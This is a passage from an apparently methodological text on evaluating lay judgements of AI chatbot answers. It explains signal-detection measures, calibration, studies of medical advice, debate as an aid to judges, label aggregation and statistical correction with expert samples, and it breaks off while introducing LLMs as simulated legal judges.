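Discrimination, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two average impressions in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between them. If *H* is the share of sound answers that judges call reasonable, and *F* is the share of flawed answers that they call reasonable, then

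*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2.

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.80) is 0.84.

| | *H* | *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before polishing | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| After polishing | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 0.44 | 0.84 | −0.86 |

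When *d′* is 0, judges approve sound and flawed answers equally often. When *c* is 0, they reject sound answers as often as they approve flawed ones, and a negative *c* means they are lenient. The polish therefore left discrimination unchanged and made the judges more lenient. In the earlier example of training on approval, by contrast, the judges got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones: approval rose from 70% to 80% for correct answers and from 40% to 60% for wrong ones, so *d′* fell from 0.78 to 0.59.

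A *d′* of 0.84 is modest. Given one sound and one flawed answer at random, these judges would think better of the sound one about 72% of the time. This figure is called the *AUC* (area under the curve), and guessing would give 50%. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people trying to tell human text from GPT-5's had a *d′* of 0.77 in one task and 0.27 in another, though they were judging the text's source and not its soundness.

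*d′* can also be negative. When the fictional AI system Theta explained its answers, participants agreed with 78.2% of its right answers and 82.8% of its wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of about −0.17. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong.

The formula gives no finite *d′* when a judge approves every sound answer, because *z*(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) therefore adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of items. A judge who approves all five sound answers and one of five flawed ones then has *H* = 5.5/6 and *F* = 1.5/6, for a *d′* of about 2.1. A judge who approves all ten has a *d′* of 0. With so few answers, the correction has a large effect, so figures for individual judges are rough.

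Judges can change their threshold without getting any better at the task. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that changing the rewards in human experiments shifts the threshold, *c*, but not people's underlying ability. If a researcher pays judges a bonus for each flawed answer they reject, the judges may simply reject more answers, including sound ones.

### How sure judges should be

Verdicts don't show whether judges know how reliable their impressions are. To measure calibration, a researcher can ask how likely each answer is to be sound, and then group the answers by what the judges said. Here are invented results for 100 answers:

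| Stated chance that the answer is sound | Number of answers | Number actually sound | Share actually sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The first and last columns would match if the judges were perfectly calibrated. They were overconfident at every level, most of all when they were nearly certain.

The *Brier score* summarises such results in one number. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated chance and *o* is 1 if the answer was sound and 0 if it was flawed. An answer given an 80% chance adds (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is sound and (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is flawed. The total for all 100 answers is

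22 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36 + 26 × 0.04 + 14 × 0.64 + 15 × 0.0025 + 5 × 0.9025 = 24.55,

so the Brier score is about 0.246. Lower is better, and anyone can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

A judge who knew only that 63% of the answers were sound, and said 63% every time, would score 0.233. That beats the judges in the table, even though the judges in the table had some idea of which answers were sound and this one had none. The reason is that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to separate the answers:

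Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution = 0.0180 + 0.2331 − 0.0056 = 0.2455.

*Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the stated chance that an answer is sound and the actual share of sound answers. *Uncertainty* depends only on how many of the answers are sound. *Resolution* is larger when the actual share differs more between confidence levels, and here it is tiny. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* points out that none of these terms separates discrimination from response bias, so a study also needs *d′* and *c*.

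*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models' confidence, illustrates that knowing more answers doesn't always mean judging better how confident to be. Its most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, at 0.103. The one human tester answered 70.5% correctly but scored 0.105, which would have placed in the top three. This result comes from one person judging their own answers, and judging a chatbot's is probably harder.

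*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the confidence of the three language models that produced them. People's confidence generally matched the accuracy of the answers less well than the models' confidence did, and it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the explanations reflected the model's confidence, so part of the problem was that people had lacked this information.

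Good calibration alone would not have been enough. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often a model is wrong from identifying which of its answers are wrong. In the paper's simulation, a model was wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% required withholding 52% of the model's valid answers.

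### Doctors' answers and AI answers

Much of the evidence on lay ratings of AI advice comes from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and the rest as low.

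They recruited 300 people for three experiments, each with about 100 participants who read ten answers apiece. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had written the answers:

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
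| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

If the accurate answers count as sound and the less accurate ones as flawed, *H* is 0.95 and *F* is 0.87. That gives a *d′* of about 0.52 and a *c* of −1.39, so participants were extremely lenient and distinguished only slightly between sound and flawed answers. Even this slight discrimination is uncertain, because the difference in validity between the two kinds of AI answer could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Combining strict and lenient judges into one percentage also tends to lower *d′* below its value for a typical judge.

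The doctors' low scores may reflect how their answers were written more than the quality of the medical content. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand (3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 and 4.48 for the AI answers), and some were full of typing errors. The accurate and inaccurate AI answers are also hard to compare because GPT-3 answered each question only once. The two groups therefore covered different questions, and one group may have contained most of the harder ones.

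An answer could also be labelled "low accuracy" without any of the four physicians calling anything in it inaccurate. Physicians were to choose "maybe" when information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, and three "maybes" and a "yes" were enough to put an answer in the low group. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people were willing to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek unnecessary medical attention. But the physicians did not rate harm, and nobody assessed whether a visit to the doctor would have been unnecessary. The results support the narrower conclusion that lay people found answers that physicians had doubts about nearly as good as answers that physicians endorsed.

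In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right between 50% and 53% of the time, about as often as by tossing a coin. Their average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so it said almost nothing about which guesses to believe. (A five-point scale can't give an exact calibration error, because "4" doesn't stand for any particular percentage.)

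The third experiment added source labels. Participants trusted the accurate AI answers more under the label "Doctor" (4.55) than under "AI" (4.10), but judged almost the same share valid (96% and 95%). The labels did not detectably affect trust in the less accurate answers. With the news comments, by contrast, a human label had helped only the fallacious ones.

The journal NEJM AI published a version of the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. GPT-3 was already old by then, and current chatbots would make different mistakes, probably fewer and less obvious ones.

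### Five physicians and ten lay raters

Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate three newer chatbots' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. The raters didn't know which chatbot had written which answer. The two groups rated different qualities, so the study can't show that either was wrong, but it can show whether answers that pleased one group also pleased the other.

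| Mean rating (1–5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues report that physicians rated the three chatbots differently while lay people found them about equally good, which holds for lay ratings of trust but not of actionability. On actionability, lay people rated ChatGPT 0.71 points above Gemini and ranked the three chatbots in the same order as the physicians did. But they found the physicians' least favourite chatbot the easiest to understand, perhaps because complete answers are longer and harder to read. A lay panel could therefore agree or disagree with physicians about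 which chatbot is best, depending on what the panel was asked to rate.

The trust question may have been a poor measure of accuracy anyway, because the lay form explained trustworthiness as whether the answer *sounds* reliable and believable. That wording encourages raters to give an impression rather than check the answer.

Within each chatbot's answers, the correlation between lay trust and physicians' ratings of accuracy was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. With only 30 answers per chatbot, the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT could easily be due to chance. Lay trust correlated with physicians' ratings of logical consistency almost as strongly as with accuracy for Gemini (0.45) and Claude (0.11), but much more strongly for ChatGPT (0.50). Only the ChatGPT result fits the idea that lay people can notice whether an answer is logically consistent more easily than whether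 its medical facts are right.

Correlations near 0.5 may be about as high as this study could have produced. The reliability of the average rating was only 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay panel. Chance variation in both sets of ratings lowers the correlation between them, and even if the two groups had exactly the same underlying opinions, the expected correlation would be roughly

√(0.49 × 0.50) ≈ 0.5.

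The true agreement about Gemini's answers could therefore be much closer than 0.47 suggests. The same correction does nothing for ChatGPT's 0.03, which stays close to zero. (The reliability figures cover all three chatbots together, so the correction is rough.)

### Errors that researchers plant

Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion by putting known errors into otherwise correct answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people learning a technical subject online with a chatbot that sometimes made factual errors. Most learners struggled to detect the errors, even though they had reading materials and internet access.

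According to Stevens Institute of Technology's news service, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, even though they had an incentive to. They averaged 25% to 30% accuracy on the practice problems when the chatbot made errors, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. The design was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. These accuracy results are harder to dismiss than ratings because they measure what people could do afterwards, which doesn't depend on how they interpreted a question about trust.

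The 15% implies that learners let about 85% of errors pass, so *F* is 0.85, but measuring discrimination also requires *H*, which depends on how often they wrongly reported correct statements. If they did so 2% of the time, *d′* would be about 1.0, meaning that they were cautious about reporting but fairly good at telling errors from correct statements. At 10%, *d′* would be about 0.25, and their reports would be little better than guesses.

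Some planted errors are easier to find than others. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of correct and incorrect claims from AI analyses of data. In two of the incorrect claims, the code produced the right result but the text misreported it, so a reader who could follow the code could catch the mistake by comparing the two. If the analysis had left out a necessary step, such as a filter, the code and the text could have agreed and both been wrong.

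The same distinction may explain where lay people and experts agree. The Amsterdam pupils agreed with the argumentation theorists that personal attacks were less reasonable than sound replies, and readers of unlabelled news comments gave the fallacious ones much lower ratings. Readers could see those flaws in the text, but an answer's text doesn't usually reveal physicians' doubts about a treatment or the true deadline for returning a deposit. In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a less wordy chatbot helped learners detect errors that contained logical fallacies, which a careful reader can find without outside knowledge.

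This explanation is plausible, but it is based on comparisons between very different studies. Short dialogues are also easier to judge than medical advice, regardless of the flaw. A direct test would put the six-week error and the 30-day error into the same set of deposit answers and compare their *d′* values.

### When experts disagree

An expert standard can contain mistakes. Together, the ratings of Afolabi and colleagues' five physicians had a reliability of 0.49, which implies only about 0.16 for a single physician by the Spearman–Brown formula. A study that compared lay ratings with one physician's ratings would therefore be comparing them mostly with noise. The low reliability may be partly because the chatbots' answers were similar in quality, which left few differences for the physicians to agree on. Afolabi and colleagues also point to the subjectivity of what the physicians were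 rating.

Such noise makes lay judges look worse than they are. Suppose they approve 90% of answers that really are sound and 50% of those that really are flawed, for a *d′* of 1.28. An expert sorts equal numbers of both, and puts one answer in five in the wrong group. The approval rates would then appear to be

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82 for the "sound" group, and
0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58 for the "flawed" group,

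and the apparent *d′* would be only 0.71. This assumes that the expert's mistakes have nothing to do with the lay judges' impressions. If a fluent style misleads both, they will approve the same bad answers, and the lay judges will look better than they are.

Experts can also be biased in one direction. Shekar and colleagues asked three of their four physicians to rate the doctors' answers as well. These physicians knew the source of every answer and rated the AI's answers as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. The two groups were made up of different people, so knowing the source may not fully explain the gap. But the physicians who sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy knew they were judging AI. If that made them harsher, some of the "low accuracy" answers were sound, and the lay people who approved of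 them were right.

More or better experts would not solve the problem for questions of value. The lawyer can say what the statute requires of a landlord who is three days late and how courts usually apply it, but legal training gives no special authority on whether it is fair for that landlord to lose the whole deposit. If 60% of tenants and 20% of lawyers think it is fair, the 40-point gap measures disagreement between the two groups. It isn't an error rate, and *d′* can't be calculated, because there is no standard for classifying the opinions as sound or flawed.

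Many answers combine the two kinds of question. Anyone can look up the deadline in the deposit advice and check the subtraction, so a researcher can score lay ratings of those parts against a known standard. With medical advice, physicians can estimate the chance that a symptom is serious, but how soon to see a doctor also depends on how a patient weighs a small risk against a day's lost pay, so a patient who finds "go today" unreasonable may still have understood the risk.

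## Ways to make lay judgements more accurate

Researchers can help lay judges find checkable mistakes in an answer by preparing the judges beforehand or giving them tools while they rate. They can also correct the results statistically afterwards. All of these methods take time or money, and some may make judges stricter without making them better at telling sound answers from flawed ones.

### Preparing the judges

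*Anchors* are example answers that show what the points on a scale mean. For a seven-point scale, a researcher might show answers about a parking fine that deserve a 2, a 4 and a 6, with a sentence explaining each score. If the answer that deserves a 2 is polished and the one that deserves a 6 is plain, judges also learn that polish doesn't count. Anchors take little work to prepare and should bring the scores of strict and lenient judges closer together, but they may not help judges notice mistakes. Judges may also adopt the opinions of whoever chose the examples.

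Practice with feedback can make lay judges more accurate. They rate answers and learn after each one whether it was sound and where any fault lay. Researchers should then test them on other kinds of fault, because people who practised on subtraction errors may have learned only to check subtraction.

Practice may make lay judges more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited through Prolific judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Those working without help were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave of the study and 82.7% in the third, after the same pool of people had done more of this work. But this was not a controlled test of practice, and weaker judges may have dropped out. Judges also slowed from 25 ratings an hour in the first wave to an average of 13 across the experiments in the third, so they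 may have improved partly by taking more time.

Researchers can also replace one general verdict with several specific questions. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) used a form that asked whether feedback to programming students acknowledged what the student had got right, identified a flaw, gave usable advice, avoided revealing the solution, and had a suitable tone. A judge who likes the tone can say so and still mark the feedback down for missing the flaw. However, the people who used the form were researchers, and the raters in *Plausibility as Failure* mixed up their criteria even when a form separated them. Raters are probably less likely to do this when they answer a narrow question, such as "Is six weeks longer than the deadline?", than when they answer a broad one about correctness.

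Hiding whether a human or an AI wrote an answer takes very little effort, and it should keep judges from excusing a fallacy because a human wrote it, as readers of the news comments seemed to do. Researchers also have to remove phrases that reveal the source, such as "As a lawyer". But judges then lose useful evidence about facts they can't check themselves.

### Time and access to search

Judges who spend 16 seconds on an answer can't check much. A form can keep the "next" button inactive for a while, but people may look at something else while they wait. Paying judges for longer sessions and letting them search the web seems more promising, though many people don't search even when they can.

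*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for three of the six, and a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded which pages participants visited.

Eighty-two participants visited an ordinary website (not an AI tool) for every question, and 63 never visited one. Participants were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to do so if they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot, and less likely if they trusted chatbots in general. Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing trust shapes the decision to check. But they measured trust after the task, so some participants may have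 trusted chatbots less because they had found mistakes while searching.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on questions where they used those tools more than usual. This suggests that their higher accuracy came from differences between people rather than from consulting the tools, so it only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that users check one AI tool with another.

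The experiment also can't show how much web search helps, since everyone had access to it. Search may have looked less useful than usual because online sources conflict on most of the questions. The method was also demanding. Participants took about 20 minutes on average, and most people who started the survey gave up when they learned they had to install the extension.

Another approach is to do the searching for the judges. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and showed different parts of its output to different groups, with about 72 people in each. On the 280 sentences that the fact-checker was least sure about, unaided judges were right 69.3% of the time. Judges who saw its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did no detectable harm on the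 others. (Those separate figures imply about 67% for unaided judges overall, so the true gain may be nearer six points than four.)

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Judges did even better when the verdict was right, reaching 86%, but significantly worse than unaided judges when it was wrong. By the third wave, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy. Help that works for beginners may therefore need retesting once they have experience.

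Judges can also check an answer one claim at a time. The six-week answer makes four claims: the deadline is 45 days, six weeks have passed, six weeks is longer than the deadline, and a late landlord loses the whole deposit. Suppose judges accept each true claim 90% of the time and catch a false one 70% of the time. If an answer passes only when a judge accepts all four claims, and the errors are independent, judges will approve

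0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of sound answers and 0.3 × 0.9³ ≈ 22% of answers with one false claim.

That gives a *d′* of about 1.18, compared with 0.84 for the lay judges in the housing lawyer example. Judges who check each claim are better at telling sound answers from unsound ones, but they also reject a third of the sound answers, and would reject even more if the answers were longer.

### Opposing arguments and critiques

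In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong in half of the cases.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and a single AI adviser on claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The judges could question the AI systems, which cited sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The judges' confidence was also better calibrated after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25. Each task took about 11 minutes, which is a long time for one verdict.

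The comparison flatters debate, because most chatbots worth consulting are right more than half the time. From Rahman and colleagues' results, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would produce

0.70 × 84 + 0.30 × 37 ≈ 70%,

the same accuracy as debate. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether the adviser is reliable.

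Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across several conditions for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person judged one question about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, with two possible answers. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

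The gain from debate looks large partly because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people were in this condition, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is about 47% to 68%. The study gives fairly good evidence that the judges improved, but doesn't establish that they ended up more accurate than guessing.

Some participants then discussed the question in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, but this did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When Carro and colleagues instead combined independent verdicts by vote, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. They also raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% by keeping only judgements made with at least 85% confidence, but this left just 27.6% of the judgements.

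Jain and colleagues tested debate by showing one group of judges two versions of the fact-checker's output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These judges did no better than unaided ones, and significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. The debate had only one round, and the judges could search the web themselves, so they may have learned little new from the arguments.

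A single critique takes less work than a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined language models as judges of code and logic problems and reported that one independent critique provided most of the benefit of a debate. Debate helped in only three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Researchers would need to test whether the same holds for people.

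Critiques can also make judges agree more without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four expert reviewers gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI critique, whereas the original scores were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The sample is tiny and doesn't show which scores were better. But a wrong critique can mislead all the judges in the same direction, and averaging their ratings won't remove the error. Asking judges for a rating before they see the critique would at least show how much it changed their ratings.

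### Known-answer items and attention checks

Researchers can measure each judge's accuracy by mixing in answers whose verdict experts have already agreed on. These should include both sound and flawed answers, since a judge who rejects everything would get a perfect score if all of them were flawed. A few such items are enough to catch people who click at random, but not to rank careful judges. Someone who gets seven out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 90%. More items would narrow that range but leave less time for the answers being studied.

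Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose option 2, test only whether people are reading, so someone can pass every check and still miss every mistake in an AI's answer. Failing one check is also weak evidence of carelessness. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) reports keeping two participants who had each failed one of three checks, because their other responses were coherent. It is safer to set exclusion rules before seeing the ratings, so that nobody can choose exclusions that favour a particular result.

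These checks are much less useful against participants who let AI answer for them. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (2026) cites experiments by Westwood in which language models passed nearly all the attention checks. Known-answer items may not help either, because a model that correctly identifies 42 days as less than 45 would look like an unusually good lay judge, and the study would overestimate how well people spot mistakes.

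How often survey participants use AI to write their answers depends on where researchers recruit them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people and found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Countermeasures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data, because people who stop using AI may write careless answers themselves. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text but requires participants to accept more monitoring.

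In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) judged the available automatic detectors unusable. Their human readers correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a text 76% of the time. Automatic detection has since improved. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against AI agents that imitated a whole respondent. These detectors need text, so they can't help when judges only choose a number.

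Other kinds of check may screen out AI agents for a while. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of AI agents. That gap will probably narrow as agents get better at understanding video.

### Giving accurate judges more weight

Combining verdicts from several people is a simple way to reduce chance errors. In the first wave of Jain and colleagues' study, taking the majority verdict from about five judges per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. In a majority vote, however, careless judges have as much weight as careful ones.

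The *Dawid–Skene* method, published in 1979, weights judges by their estimated accuracy and doesn't require any known answers. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, it estimates a table of errors for each judge. For yes-or-no verdicts, the table comes down to two numbers, the share of sound answers the judge approves and the share of flawed answers the judge approves. The method works as follows:

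1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a first guess.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate each judge's two approval rates and the overall share of sound answers.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each answer is sound, given who approved it.
4. Recalculate the approval rates from these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method has arrived at these rates for three judges, who then disagree about an answer:

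| Judge | Approves sound answers | Approves flawed answers | Verdict on this answer | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | Unreasonable | 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 |
| Ben | 95% | 80% | Reasonable | 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19 |
| Carl | 95% | 80% | Reasonable | 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19 |

If half of all answers are sound, the odds that this one is sound are 0.125 × 1.19 × 1.19 ≈ 0.18, or a probability of about 15%. The majority approved the answer, but Ben and Carl approve nearly everything, so their approval is only weak evidence that it is sound.

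Dawid–Skene's advantage over a majority vote varies a lot. In a simulation of people sorting shop products into categories, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found it six to seven percentage points more accurate, but only 3.0 to 3.5 points more accurate when none of the simulated people were adversarial. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites studies in which a majority vote of 10 to 20 fairly accurate raters did better.

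How well the Dawid–Skene method works depends largely on whether judges make their mistakes independently, as it assumes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that language models violate this assumption because they share training data and designs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine language models as judges on four datasets and found that Dawid–Skene ranged from 1.3 points worse than a majority vote to 0.8 points better.

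Lay judges can share errors too. If most of them accept polished but flawed answers, the first guess will be wrong for those answers, and the method will treat the few judges who noticed the flaws as unreliable. Repeating the steps can then make the result worse. Researchers can avoid this by using items with known answers to estimate each judge's error rates directly. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) studies this approach with language models as judges. For lay judges, the known items would need to include some polished but flawed answers to reveal the shared error.

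### Correcting a large lay sample with a small expert one

Researchers can also estimate what share of a chatbot's answers is sound by measuring the lay judges' error on a sample and subtracting it. Suppose lay judges call 80% of 1,000 answers reasonable, and experts then judge 100 of the 1,000, picked at random. If the lay judges approved 78% of that sample and the experts approve 62%, the lay judges were 16 percentage points too generous. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 answers is 80 − 16 = 64%.

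If *f* is the lay verdict on an answer and *Y* is the expert verdict, with 1 for "reasonable" and 0 for "unreasonable", the formula is

corrected share = (average of *f* over all *N* answers) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* answers that experts checked).

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a general method that includes this formula, which survey statisticians already knew as the *difference estimator*. The method is meant for easily obtained predictions from a machine-learning system, but it assumes nothing about how that system works, so lay verdicts can be used instead.

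The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*) / *n* + variance of *f* / *N*).

Suppose the lay judges approved 20 of the answers that the experts rejected, and rejected 4 that the experts approved. The variance of *f* − *Y* is then 0.24 − 0.16² ≈ 0.214, and the variance of *f* is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The margin is

1.96 × √(0.214 / 100 + 0.16 / 1,000) ≈ 0.094,

so the true share is probably between about 55% and 73%. (The formula treats the 100 answers as separate from the 1,000. Here they are among them, which makes the real margin slightly smaller.)

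The experts' 100 verdicts alone would have given 62%, with a margin of 9.5 points, so the lay ratings added almost nothing. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) explains that the correction improves precision only if the difference between lay and expert verdicts (*f* − *Y*) varies less than the expert verdicts themselves (*Y*). Here the variances are 0.214 and 0.236. The gain in precision depends on how consistent the lay judges' error is. If they were 16 points too generous because they approved 16 flawed answers and never rejected a sound one, the margin would fall to 7.6 points.

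*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the cheap ratings a weight, *λ*, and remains unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimate in the original example becomes

0.5 × 80 + (62 − 0.5 × 78) = 63%,

with a margin of about 8.5 points. Getting the same precision from experts alone would take about 27 more expert verdicts, so the lay ratings are worth collecting only if they cost less than that.

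The correction depends on experts checking a random sample. If they checked only answers on which lay judges disagreed, the 16 points would apply only to such answers. The lay judges also have to rate the checked answers under the same conditions as the rest, without being trained on the experts' verdicts on those 100 answers. Even then, the result estimates how the experts would have judged all the answers, including any mistakes they would have made.

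The correction also applies only to the average, so it doesn't identify which answers are flawed. Researchers can't use the same 16-point correction for another chatbot. If the second chatbot's answers are more polished, lay judges may overrate them by 25 points, so a fair comparison requires experts to rate a sample of answers from each chatbot.

### Which remedies suit which study

Someone who has practised on fifty answers about tenancy deposits, with feedback from a lawyer, no longer judges as an ordinary tenant would. This is a serious objection to training if the study is meant to measure how the public judges answers, but not if the researcher only wants to find flawed ones.

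| Aim of the study | Useful remedies | Remedies that would distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| To learn what the public thinks of the answers | Clear questions, attention checks | Training, critiques, weighting by accuracy, expert correction |
| To learn how often users notice mistakes | Known flaws, and the labels and search tools that users really have | Training, or help that users wouldn't have |
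| To learn how good the answers are | Blinding, training, evidence, weighting, expert correction | Few, if experts check the result |

In the first case, the uncorrected 80% is the right figure to report, because the researcher wants to know how many people approve, not whether they should. In the second, the gap between the lay judges' 80% and the corrected 64% shows how lenient users are, so both figures belong in the report.

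Removing participants can distort a sample as much as training them can. If older participants fail known-answer items more often, removing everyone who fails will leave a younger panel. As with failed manipulation checks, researchers can report results with and without the removed participants.

Whether it is fair for a late landlord to lose the whole deposit is a question of value. If 70% of judges think it is fair, Dawid–Skene will treat the other 30% as mistaken and give their opinions less weight. Feedback during training can also treat some opinions as mistaken, if the person giving it has a view about what is fair. For questions like this, a researcher can teach judges what the law says and how to check the dates, then report the full spread of their opinions about fairness.

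## Using language models in place of lay judges

Recruiting and checking lay judges is expensive, so some researchers ask language models for ratings instead. They may want the model to predict what lay people would say about an answer or to give its own verdict.

In the invented 2×2 example, lay judges gave the polished six-week answer an average of 4.9 out of 7. A model that predicts lay ratings well should also predict about 4.9, but a model that judges answers well should rate this one much lower, because six weeks is 42 days, which is less than 45. Researchers therefore have to test a model's predictions against real lay judges' ratings, and its own verdicts against an expert standard. If the model's own verdict on this answer matches the lay average, it has probably missed the mistake too.

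According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), researchers who use models to draw conclusions about people need evidence that the models respond as people do, but in a study of AI behaviour, differences between the models' responses and people's are also informative.

### Three legal experiments rerun with models

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) reran three published studies of lay legal judgement with models such as GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each case went to a fresh session, so a model couldn't adjust its answer to fit an earlier one. Arbel ran every study with and without *personas*, which are instructions to answer as a particular person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat.

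In the first two studies, Arbel counted a model as aligned with people if its ratings moved in the same direction as theirs when the facts changed. The size of the movement could differ, and often did:

| Change in the facts | Rating | Effect on people | Effect on models with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
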